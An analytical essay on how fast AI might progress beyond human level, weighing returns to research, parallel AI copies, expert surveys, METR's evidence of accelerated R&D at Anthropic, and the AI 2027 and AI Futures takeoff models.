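AI systems fall much further short of human professionals in ordinary paid work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. So even the best of these systems did worse than a competent freelancer on most projects, in the same month that Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis.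 The gap is closing quickly, since the best agent scored only 2.5 percent in October 2025.

Reliability explains part of the difference. In November 2026, Google researchers published *Humanity's First Exam*, with 544 questions that people find easy, built from questions that at least one model had got wrong. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. When the researchers required consistent success over repeated tries and close variants of each question, the average fell to 86 percent. If errors are independent, a system that is right 97 percent of the time gets five answers in a row right 86 percent of the time, so rare mistakes can add up to a fall of this size. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers.

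A lab can discard thousands of failed attempts at a proof and publish the one that Lean accepts, so famous theorems show the best a system can do in many attempts. The exam and the freelance projects come closer to showing how reliably it performs. A freelance client, for example, sees only the finished video or floor plan, which one bad mistake can spoil.

Williams suggests that AI may be able to solve the toughest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding. He also notes the opposite possibility, that the same kind of ability will speed up work on AI itself. We can't tell which is right from the mathematical results, because almost all of them come from work that a program can check. Genewein and colleagues' definition of superintelligence requires a system to outdo large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. AI has arguably outdone such groups on a few dozen mathematical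 problems, sometimes with human guidance, but it still does worse than individual people on many everyday tasks.

We can infer even less from these results about levels far above the present one. The problems a system has solved set only a minimum for what it can do, since a stronger model or a larger budget may solve others next month. We also have no scale for measuring how much more capable a system would have to be to prove P ≠ NP than to prove the Riemann hypothesis. After solving one such problem, AI might solve the next with similar effort, or it might need a thousand times as much.

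## Whether more copies and more research effort outrun harder problems

If AI's next step beyond the best people requires a thousand times as much effort as the last, developers might still complete it quickly by applying a thousand times as much effort. The number of human researchers can't grow that fast, because raising and training each one takes decades. Once AI does the research, a developer can copy a trained model in minutes and run as many copies as the developer's chips allow.

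### Organisations as working examples

No single person could design and build an airliner, but companies do it routinely. Human organisations are therefore a working example of ability beyond any individual's. They show that such ability is possible, roughly how it works, and what resources are enough to achieve it. The worry that there is no working example applies to a group of human-level AI systems only once the group outdoes the best human organisations.

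Copies of one model should also be easier to organise than people. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) notes that new copies can start with the same training and knowledge of a project, and can exchange code and experiment logs without years of education. Unlike human researchers, they also presumably won't leave to found a competitor.

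The forum post *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* adds that if one copy learns something through further training, developers can give all the others the same training. In a reply, one reader doubts that this works on a large scale. Training a model on one task slightly worsens its performance on others, so developers probably can't merge a million separately trained copies into one model with all their skills. Copies also have little to share if they learn little on the job. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) thinks that current models are less productive because they lack abilities such as learning on the job, but he still expects superintelligence by 2030.

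The number of copies could grow very fast. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year, it will increase by a factor of 10 billion in a decade. Someone who can run one copy of a model today could then run more copies of it than there are people. The actual number of copies would be smaller if developers spent some of the increase on larger training runs or on letting each copy think for longer, or if more capable models needed more computing power each.

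MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times faster than that of people. Global research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. If AI did the equivalent of 1 percent of all human research and its contribution grew tenfold a year, it would overtake human research after about two years and be nearly nine times as large a year later. This assumes AI can do every part of the work. If it can't, the parts only people can do will hold back the rest.

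### Faster or cleverer

Trammell explains why twice as many researchers may not make twice the progress. Two identical factories make twice as many cars as one, but two teams that write the same paper produce only one paper's worth of knowledge. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results. Some tasks also have to wait for others. In Trammell's example, engineers are trying to double the productivity of a robot factory. However many of today's engineers join the team, they can't do it in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds.

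Even a small amount of sequential work limits how much extra copies can speed up a project. If a tenth of the project has to happen in sequence and copies can divide the rest equally, 10 copies finish it 5.3 times faster than one copy, and 100 copies finish it 9.2 times faster. No number of copies can finish it more than 10 times faster.

Identical copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that Einstein and Bohr together may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have. He expects that developers will eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones, because they can alter a neural network much more freely than a brain.

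In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) argues that running more agents mostly makes AI faster and does much less to help it solve harder problems. In the experiments he reviews, the gains on hard problems often shrink very quickly as the number of agents rises, and may stop. He also cites figures from OpenAI, where tokens used per researcher rose 124-fold but experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. If experiments grew by the same percentage with each doubling of tokens, each doubling came with roughly 7 percent more experiments.

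That is a poor return, but it doesn't measure how good the experiments were. An experiment needs chips as well as a designer, so a lab can't run 124 times as many just because it has enough agents to plan them, though it may be able to choose better ones. Naam also extrapolates the measured gains to a billion agents, far beyond any experiment, and admits that he has less data than he would like.

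The difference between faster and cleverer matters less when the gain in speed is very large. OpenAI's 10,000 copies worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for 88 hours, or about 100 years of work for one copy. If one copy could have found the proof in a century, the group added only speed, but without it people would have waited that long for the result. Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, isn't sure how much the limits on swarms matter while the underlying models keep improving so quickly.

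Others share Naam's doubts. *Lossy self-improvement* argues that the more agents and computing power developers apply to a problem, the more loss and repetition they will see. *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026) objects that groups of people can be stupid as well as intelligent, so groups of agents may not repeat our successes.

Trammell proposes a direct test in which researchers give larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for the same length of time and see when extra agents mostly duplicate work. He thinks researchers have barely studied this question, so estimates of what a million copies could achieve are still largely guesses.

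### Ideas that get harder to find

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues studied how much research it takes to keep a technology improving. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, the pace known as Moore's law, took roughly 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) uses this result to argue that AI will not improve itself at an accelerating rate for long. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. The easiest fish are caught first, and those left are deeper and warier. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Thorstad argues that the difficulty lies in the problems themselves,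 so it will remain when AI takes over the research.

He adds that in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the search for oil, exponential growth in computing power brought at best linear improvement in performance. He also warns against assuming that fast growth will continue indefinitely. A model from 1960, for example, projected that the world's population would become infinite by 2026.

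Thorstad accepts that AI may go somewhat beyond current knowledge even if ideas get harder to find. He mainly disputes the claim that growth will keep accelerating until AI is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Someone who defines superintelligence less ambitiously can accept much of his argument and still expect superintelligence soon.

Harder problems also don't have to mean slower progress, as *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) notes. A comment on *Summary*, a forum post about Thorstad's paper, objects that the research output of AI systems might grow faster than the difficulty of improving them. This depends on a quantity that researchers can try to measure.

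### The threshold at r = 1

The returns to research, *r*, are the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. When software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many equally capable AI systems. If *A* is software efficiency and *E* is all the research effort so far, then in suitable units

$$A = E^{\,r}$$

Suppose AI does all the research, the number of chips is fixed, and the effort supplied each month is proportional to *A*, because better software runs more AI researchers. Then:

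1. For *A* to double, *E* has to grow by a factor of $2^{1/r}$.
2. The next doubling needs the same factor again, but starts from a total that is already $2^{1/r}$ times as large. Each doubling therefore takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much new effort as the last.
3. After each doubling there are twice as many AI researchers, so they supply effort twice as fast.
4. Each doubling therefore takes $2^{1/r}/2 = 2^{1/r-1}$ times as long as the last.

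If the first doubling takes six months, the results are:

| *r* | Effort per doubling, compared with the last | Time per doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 1.78 | 0.89 | 38 months |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 60 months |
| 0.8 | 2.38 | 1.19 | 148 months |

Ideas get harder to find in every row, but progress still speeds up whenever *r* is above 1, because the number of researchers doubles while the effort required less than doubles.

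Moore's law shows that research productivity can fall even when *r* is high. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, so *r* was about 5. Chip progress didn't accelerate, because people did the research and better chips didn't increase the number of people. If AI researchers ran on the chips, better chips could increase the number of researchers, but they would have to wait for factories to produce each new generation.

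Estimates for AI software are closer to the threshold. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites an estimate that the training efficiency of language models doubled about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. It concludes that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which would put *r* above 1, but the evidence doesn't rule out a value below 1.

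The calculation also assumes that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much useful research. If they duplicate work and do only 1.41 times as much, then with *r* at 1.2 each doubling takes 26 percent longer than the last. Estimates of *r* based on past data already include some duplication among people, so subtracting all of it would count some of it twice. In Trammell's model, an explosion goes ahead as usual if methods for dividing up research improve as fast as the workforce grows. It is slower if they lag somewhat, and doesn't happen if they improve only enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth.

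### If returns fall past human level

The worry about the missing example is that *r* will fall once AI has passed the best people. Suppose *r* is 1.2 for the first five doublings, until AI matches the best human researchers, and 0.8 after that. These five doublings take 6.0, 5.3, 4.8, 4.2 and 3.8 months. The sixth takes 5.8 months and the tenth nearly 12. The sixth through tenth take 43 months in total, compared with 14 if *r* had stayed at 1.2.

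Measuring *r* during the first five doublings would give 1.2 in both cases. Even perfectly accurate measurements from that period can't rule out a fall in *r* above human level. They also give no reason to expect a fall, and *r* could rise if more capable AI finds better ways to do research.

A fall may also affect only part of the process. Researchers can raise software efficiency by making an existing system run on fewer chips, and they have that system as a working example. Even if AI far more intelligent than people proved very hard to design, developers could keep making human-level AI cheaper to run and use more copies of it to work on the harder problem.

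AI software also improves by gaining new abilities, and Forethought thinks these may have contributed even more than efficiency gains. If most future progress also has to come from new abilities, the lack of an example could reduce *r* considerably.

### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimated in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* whether AI already contributes enough to its own development to keep progress accelerating without more staff or computing power. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. One point on the index is the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

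They assumed that software efficiency and research effort each tripled every year, which makes *r* about 1. They also estimated that 1 percent more software efficiency adds 0.065 points to a model's score. Acceleration can sustain itself only if those 0.065 points raise research productivity by 1 percent, or about 15 percent per point.

Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive, after models had gained 16 points since early 2025. That works out to a productivity gain of roughly 9 percent per point, compounded, which is a little over half of what would make the loop self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They also think the benefit of each point has been rising, so the loop could become self-sustaining soon.

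Their answer is sensitive to the inputs. In one of the estimates they list, algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still triples, *r* is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7 percent, so a gain of 9 percent per point is enough.

The same index helps answer Thorstad's objection about linear gains. On these figures, each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points, so ability does rise only linearly with the number of doublings. But if the doublings come faster, ability also rises faster over time.

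An earlier essay by Naam (2026), *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, uses the same model and concludes that the loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Much of the difference from Cunningham and colleagues' result could come from how AI's help is measured. Replacing the fourfold gain with OpenAI's 1.6-fold increase in experiments, for instance, makes the loop about five times too weak. Naam still expects very rapid progress and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

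More direct evidence came in November 2026 from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its team spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic, and Lorica (2026) summarises the results in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI help. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the tests. Including models from other labs lowers it to 1.4 times.

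Mowshowitz (2026) stresses in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

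A doubled pace counts against Naam's view that AI progress shows no sign of acceleration, but it doesn't show that acceleration has become self-sustaining. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but labs have also been using much more computing power to run AI agents for research. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, and growth like that can't continue for long.

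In September 2026, Anthropic used ratings from its own models to estimate that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Even if Claude had done that 26 percent instantly, the other 74 percent would have limited the overall speed-up to 1.35 times. So if AI accounts for most of a doubling in pace, it must also have helped a great deal with the work that people led.

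AI's research taste seems to be improving too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for Claude models from 2025. By contrast, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* tested agents on questions from new papers whose answers they couldn't find online. Experts who had spent months on those questions judged the results. That test is closer to real research, but it covered only two papers, and the experts knew that an AI had written the answers.

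### Waiting for experiments and chips

AI systems that do research need chips to run on and more chips to test their ideas. In 2024, about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing went to experiments and other work that didn't directly produce a released model, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. A larger AI workforce will speed up research a great deal if clever planning can replace most experiments, but if every idea needs a large test, most of the new researchers will be waiting for chips. One attempt to measure how far researchers can replace computing power was inconclusive. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that experts disagree so widely because strong evidence is lacking.

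Some software improvements are also useful only in larger models. If many are, a lab with a fixed number of chips would eventually gain little from further ideas, however good its AI researchers were. Forethought expects developers to find ways around these limits, partly because better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs in the past. Further reductions would let a lab run more tests on the same chips.

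The time needed to make each improvement is a separate limit. In the table's first row, where *r* is 2, the tenth doubling takes eight days. Developers would have to find, test and install an improvement of that size in about a week, although training a new model can take months. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord shows that growth can't approach infinity in a finite time unless the time per generation rapidly approaches zero. If each generation takes at least three months, there can be no more than four a year, but progress could still accelerate if each generation brought a larger gain than the last.

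Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, calculates how much intelligence can speed up a search that depends on testing. In his model, an agent with intelligence *β* picks the best available hypothesis with probability *β* and otherwise picks at random. If a share *f* of all hypotheses leads to progress, an agent with intelligence $\beta_1$ progresses faster than one with $\beta_2$ by a factor of

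$$\frac{\beta_1 + (1-\beta_1)f}{\beta_2 + (1-\beta_2)f}$$

When $\beta_1$ is larger than $\beta_2$, this factor can't exceed $\beta_1/\beta_2$, however difficult the task. For example, an agent with a $\beta$ of 0.9 is at most nine times as fast as an agent with a $\beta$ of 0.1. It is 4.8 times as fast if one hypothesis in ten is useful, and 8.3 times as fast if one in a hundred is. In Luuk's simulations of these two agents, the first was between 1.8 and 8.9 times as fast as the second. Even an agent that always chose the best hypothesis took about 95 times as long to finish when each test took 100 times as long.

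The limit of nine depends on where Luuk places the weaker agent. Nobody knows where human researchers would fall on this scale, and if they were at 0.001, the limit would be 900. The model also leaves out much of what makes a scientist good, since an agent can't think of a hypothesis that isn't on the list or invent a quicker test. Luuk's result about slow tests is more robust. But he accepts that purely digital work allows much faster trial and error, and most AI research is digital.

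More money might sustain the acceleration if better software alone can't. Cunningham and colleagues point out that more capable AI can earn more revenue, which pays for more chips and data. They cite an estimate that the total computing capacity of the world's AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. This loop is slower, because it depends on factories, power supplies and permission to build. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition stopped at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States. In a note for METR (2026), two of the same researchers list shortages of data, computing power and experiments among the reasons why an acceleration might not last. They don't find the evidence for any of these reasons overwhelming, and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

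## What experts expect and what takeoff models assume

Since 2012, surveys have asked AI researchers how long it would take to get from human-level AI to something far better. The typical respondent gave this at least a 50 percent chance of happening within 30 years, but only about a 10 percent chance within two. In some takeoff models, the same step takes about a year. The difference depends heavily on what the modellers assume about research ability above that of the best human researcher.

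### Surveys of the years after human level

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report a survey of four groups in 2012 and 2013. They asked people to assume that a machine would one day carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They then asked how likely it was that, within two years and within 30 years of that point, machine intelligence would greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median answers were:

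| Group | Replies | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 10% | 60% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 of 250 | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 5% | 50% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 10% | 75% |

People who attend conferences on general AI strongly influenced the overall figure of 75 percent, because they supplied over 40 percent of the replies and were by far the most confident. The most cited authors put the probability at about 50 percent.

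The overall medians are roughly what someone would give if they thought the chance was the same every year. A 10 percent chance every two years compounds to 79 percent over 30 years and reaches 50 percent after about 13. But the period starts when a machine matches a typical person, so it includes progress from there to the level of the best people, a range with plenty of human examples.

In 2016 AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 of 1,634 replied. It asked about progress after the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent gave a 10 percent chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of that point, and a 50 percent chance within 30 years. In 2022, with 738 replies, the 30-year figure was 60 percent.

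These numbers are lower than Müller and Bostrom's 75 percent, as we would expect if respondents think progress beyond human level will be slow. The gap may also reflect the different samples and the wording, since "vastly better" is a higher bar than "greatly surpasses". But AI Impacts also counted machines that were merely vastly cheaper, which requires no extra intelligence.

AI Impacts ran the newest large survey in 2023, with 2,778 respondents. One question described a feedback loop in which AI does nearly all research and makes technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. In each survey since 2016, about half the respondents, or slightly more, have given this argument at least even odds of being right. Many of the same people presumably also gave a low chance of vastly superior machines within two years. These views are compatible because five years is longer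 than two and technology can speed up without vastly better minds.

### Forecasts from 2026

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel survey from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of their tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree such a system exists before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Because the 2050 date depends on that assumption, the experts' figures imply only about a 40 percent chance of AGI by then.

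These dates are for reaching roughly the top of the human range. The panel came closest to forecasting what follows when it answered a question about AI's impact by 2040. On average, experts gave an 11 percent chance that the impact would be comparable to the rise of humans, the highest level on the scale. That is lower than the chance of AGI by 2039 implied by their AGI dates, about 20 percent, so they don't seem to think AGI is certain to transform the world at once. This comparison is crude because it compares an average with a median.

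The panel may have been too cautious about the near term. Its median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, the longest software tasks AI could do with 80 percent reliability would take a human expert 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours.

Later in the year, individual forecasts changed a good deal. On 13 November, Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because it advanced so fast in mathematics. Answers are easiest to check in mathematics, so progress there is an optimistic guide to progress in other fields.

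The researcher Ege Erdil still expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published two weeks later, Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. Erdil and Patel had seen the same mathematical results, so their disagreement must be about what those results imply for other work.

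### How much weight opinions can bear

Small changes in wording can move the answers by decades. In the 2023 survey, the median date was 2047 for machines that beat people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Deployment takes longer than invention, which explains some of the 69-year gap. But Sarma and colleagues note that even with a single definition, the framing of the question can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years. They also point out that the field has no resolved AGI forecasts to check anyone's accuracy against.

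Expert opinion has also changed a lot. At a 2006 conference marking 50 years of AI research, participants voted on when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Müller and Bostrom report that 41 percent of the 123 votes were for more than 50 years in the future, and another 41 percent were for never. In their own survey six or seven years later, the median date for a machine that matches a typical human in most professions was 2040.

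Forecasters who follow AI closely tend to revise their timelines in the same direction at about the same time. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks a number of them and finds that only one moved his date earlier during 2025, while everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. Ten forecasts made in response to the same few model releases provide much less evidence than ten independent ones.

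Surveys therefore show that only a minority of AI researchers expect a stall at human level, and only a minority expect a takeoff of under two years. Nobody asked the respondents for their reasons, so we can't tell from their answers whether the missing example matters. Someone who answered "50 percent within 30 years" may have been thinking of harder problems, a shortage of chips or government regulation, or may have had no specific reason in mind. Takeoff models are more useful here because building one requires writing down its assumptions.

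### Nineteen years, then ninety-five

In April 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland published their takeoff forecast as a supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. They assume a leading company has a superhuman coder by March 2027 and gets no more computing power for training after that. For each later milestone, they estimate how many years a fixed staff would need to reach it without AI help, then divide by how much AI speeds up the work.

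The step from SAR, which matches the best human AI researcher, to SIAR, which is far better, takes a median of 19 human-only years. Kokotajlo and Lifland get this figure as follows:

1. People will have done about 10 years' worth of research, at the 2025 rate, when AI first matches the company's median researcher.
2. Getting from there to the best researcher takes about 5 more years. Total research has then grown from 10 years to 15, a factor of 1.5.
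3. SIAR is twice as far above the best researcher as the best is above the median, counted in doublings. So total research has to grow by a factor of 1.5 twice more, to 15 × 1.5² = 33.75 years.
4. The difference between 33.75 and 15 is about 19 years.

Research gets harder in this calculation, so twice the distance takes nearly four times as long, but it gets harder at the same rate above the best human as below. The third step assumes that the relationship between effort and ability is the same where there are no human examples as where there are, and makes no adjustment for the lack of examples. If each gain in ability above the best human took twice as many doublings of effort, total research would have to grow by a factor of 1.5 four times in succession, and the step would take 61 years.

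Kokotajlo and Lifland treat the step from SIAR to ASI, which has to be far better than people at every cognitive task, as about one and a half times as large as the previous one. The simple calculation gives 80 human-only years for this step, and their simulation, which varies the inputs, gives a median of 95.

Their 80 percent interval is 2.3 to 380 years for the first of these steps and 2.4 to 1,000,000 years for the second. Most of this uncertainty comes from compounding. If getting from the median researcher to the best takes 25 years instead of 5, the same arithmetic gives 394 years for SAR to SIAR, so an error of a factor of 5 within the human range becomes an error of a factor of 20 just above it. Kokotajlo and Lifland think a million years is probably too high, but they consider it conceivable that software progress alone would slow down dramatically before ASI.

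### How a century becomes six months

A progress multiplier of 25 means that AI software research goes 25 times faster with AI help than without it. Kokotajlo and Lifland assign multipliers of 25 to a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), 250 to a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) and 2,000 to artificial superintelligence (ASI).

The figure of 25 comes mainly from a chain of estimates. If every researcher worked 30 times faster with the same chips, each would have a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of thought. Kokotajlo and Lifland used informal polls about working with less computing power to estimate that research would go only about 7 times faster. Having 30 times as many workers would multiply that by 3, and making them all as good as the best would multiply it by another 2.5. Copies of one model share blind spots, which might cut the total by about half, to 26. An estimate based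 on interviews with five current or former staff of AI companies gave 24. A longer list of separate speed-ups gave 417, which Kokotajlo and Lifland set aside because it felt too high.

To get the figure of 250 for SIAR, they asked eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster a company would progress if all its researchers were as good as its best rather than its median. The median answer was about six times, with a factor of 3.25 coming from research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. SIAR is above the best researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median, so they multiplied the speed by 3.25², or roughly 10. This again applies a gap measured among people to abilities above the human range. For ASI the same method would multiply the speed by almost 18, but they reduced this to 8 because they expected returns to fall.

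The multiplier rises during each step as the AI improves. Let *H* be the human-only years, and suppose the multiplier grows exponentially from $m_0$ to $m_1$ over them. After *x* human-only years' worth of progress, it is $m_0(m_1/m_0)^{x/H}$. Each small piece of progress takes its human-only time divided by the multiplier, and adding up the pieces gives the calendar time:

$$T = \int_0^H \frac{dx}{m_0\,(m_1/m_0)^{x/H}} = \frac{H}{m_0}\cdot\frac{1 - m_0/m_1}{\ln(m_1/m_0)}$$

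For SAR to SIAR, this is (19/25) × 0.9/2.303, or 0.30 years. For SIAR to ASI, it is (95/250) × 0.875/2.079, or 0.16 years. The formula also shows what the ends of the intervals would mean:

| Step and multipliers | Human-only years | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|
| SAR to SIAR, 25 to 250 | 2.3 | 13 days |
| | 19 | 3.6 months |
| | 380 | 5.9 years |
| SIAR to ASI, 250 to 2,000 | 2.4 | 1.5 days |
| | 95 | 1.9 months |
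| | 1,000,000 | about 1,700 years |

At the median values, 114 years of human research fit into five and a half months. Dividing by such large multipliers makes even a severe increase in difficulty look minor. For example, doubling the difficulty above the level of the best researcher gives 61 years of human-only research, which becomes slightly less than one calendar year.

But the multipliers depend on the same assumption as the human-only years. If research taste were hard to improve beyond the best human, the multiplier would stop rising too. With the median human-only years and a multiplier held at 25, the two steps take 0.8 and 3.8 years, or about four and a half years together. So a forecaster who adds a penalty to the human-only years but leaves the multipliers unchanged counts only part of the effect.

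Kokotajlo and Lifland also asked professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch. Three of them gave median estimates of 11.5 human-only years to get from SAR to SIAR, which is fewer than 19, but a full calendar year with AI's help. They evidently expected AI to help much less. No one has yet observed a multiplier near 25. METR estimated in autumn that the pace of progress at Anthropic had about doubled.

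### Why they assume so much headroom

Kokotajlo and Lifland think that AI at the limits of intelligence would be at least 1,000 times as good as the top humans at choosing experiments. Their main evidence is how much people differ in ability. Top researchers seem several times as productive as the median researcher at the same company, who is already far better than most people in the field, and the differences don't seem to shrink towards the top. If human ability were close to a limit, one would expect the best people to be about equally good.

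They also offer a rule of thumb based on Lindy's law, which holds that something will probably last roughly as long again as it already has. By analogy, the part of the range of ability that we can't see is probably about as large as the part we can.

Kokotajlo and Lifland infer from this that if there were a thousand or a million Earths, someone on one of them would have perhaps ten times the research taste of our best researcher. AI designers can search even more widely, since they can change a network's size, structure and way of learning. Kokotajlo and Lifland call this highly speculative, and compare themselves to a caveman who has waded into the sea until he can't stand and wonders how deep it gets miles from shore.

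The absence of bunching is reasonable evidence against a ceiling at exactly human level. But that evidence comes from a handful of opinions, and a researcher can seem six times as productive because of luck, seniority or access to chips. The factor of ten is harder to support. In their later model, research taste follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and the best researcher in a thousand is 3.7 times as good as the median. If there are a million researchers today, the best one across a million Earths would be only about 2.6 times as good as the best on ours. Reaching ten times requires either a distribution with more extreme outliers or a mind unlike any human's, and there is no example of such a mind.

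### Extrapolating research taste

In December 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues replaced the forecast with a fuller model, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). It allows for growth in computing power and drops the human-only years. Lifland has since called those years the biggest weakness of the earlier method, because it is hard to know how to ask anyone about them.

The new model treats progress as the product of how many experiments a company can run and how good its research taste is. Better coding mainly increases the number of experiments, but the supply of chips soon limits that gain. Better taste makes every experiment more useful, so the authors expect any very fast takeoff to come mainly from taste.

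Two quantities decide whether taste alone can keep progress accelerating. One is *m*, the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of software efficiency. The other is *β*, the number of times cumulative research effort has to double to produce that doubling of efficiency. Each doubling of the speed of research then takes

$$2^{\beta/m - 1}$$

times as long as the one before. This is the calculation for the returns to research, *r*, with *m*/*β* in place of *r*, so the threshold is again 1. At Lifland's median values, *β*/*m* is 0.315/0.248, or 1.27, and each doubling takes 20 percent longer than the last. In the 2025 forecast, each had taken only about 70 percent as long as the last.

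The authors are very unsure of both quantities. In 38 percent of their simulations, successive doublings get faster, and in 17 percent they speed up at least as sharply as in the 2025 forecast. Many of the other 62 percent still reach ASI fairly soon, because growing computing power and better coding also contribute to progress.

Most of the change came from a lower estimate of how quickly AI improves at research taste. The authors based this estimate on how fast AI has moved through the human range on a variety of other measures. This evidence is a better basis than intuition, but it all comes from ranges where people had already shown what good performance looks like. The model extends the trend upwards. As effective compute grows, AI keeps gaining standard deviations of taste, and each one raises the value of an experiment by the same percentage. An overall limit on taste eventually slows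 this down, but the authors say it makes little difference around the human range.

One commenter on the post calculates that, under this assumption, an AI nine standard deviations above the median researcher would choose experiments about 50 times as well, but has "no idea" whether that is right. The authors checked the assumption within the human range by asking twelve people to estimate how taste differs between researchers at the median, at the 90th percentile and at the top. Their answers suggest that each standard deviation near the top adds about as much as one lower down. This is evidence against returns to talent shrinking just below the level of the best human, but a survey of people can't show whether returns shrink above that level.

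The authors adjust the results for what the model leaves out. With Lifland's input values, the model gives a 26 percent chance of getting from an automated coder, an AI that can replace a company's whole coding staff, to ASI within a year, and a 43 percent chance within three years. Lifland raised these to 30 and 60 percent, mainly because AI could also speed up chip design and production. Kokotajlo trusts the model less on takeoff speed than on when coding will be automated. He also thinks disputes about how to model takeoff currently matter more than evidence about the value of any one input.

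### Revisions during 2026

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moves Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, because AI agents were improving at coding faster than expected. This helps estimate when takeoff starts, but it is little evidence of how hard further progress will be after AI passes the best researchers.

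The next revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), adds to its takeoff model the time needed to train a new AI before a software improvement can take effect, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. This is the limit on time per generation that Ord had identified for Forethought. Lifland also raised his estimates of AI's research taste, which makes fast takeoffs more likely, after seeing early results from a test by P-Zero Research. According to Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, those results put Claude Opus 5 level with expert humans on tasks whose answers can be checked.

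The three forecasters differ on how fast taste improves, in standard deviations gained as effective compute grows, and on how much better the top researcher is than the median. Putting their figures into the December formula, with Lifland's other values unchanged, shows how much this matters:

| Estimates | Rate of improvement in taste | Top researcher compared with median | Each doubling compared with the last |
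|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | 2.1 | 3.7 times | 20% longer |
| Lifland, mid-2026 | 2.3 | 4 times | 7% longer |
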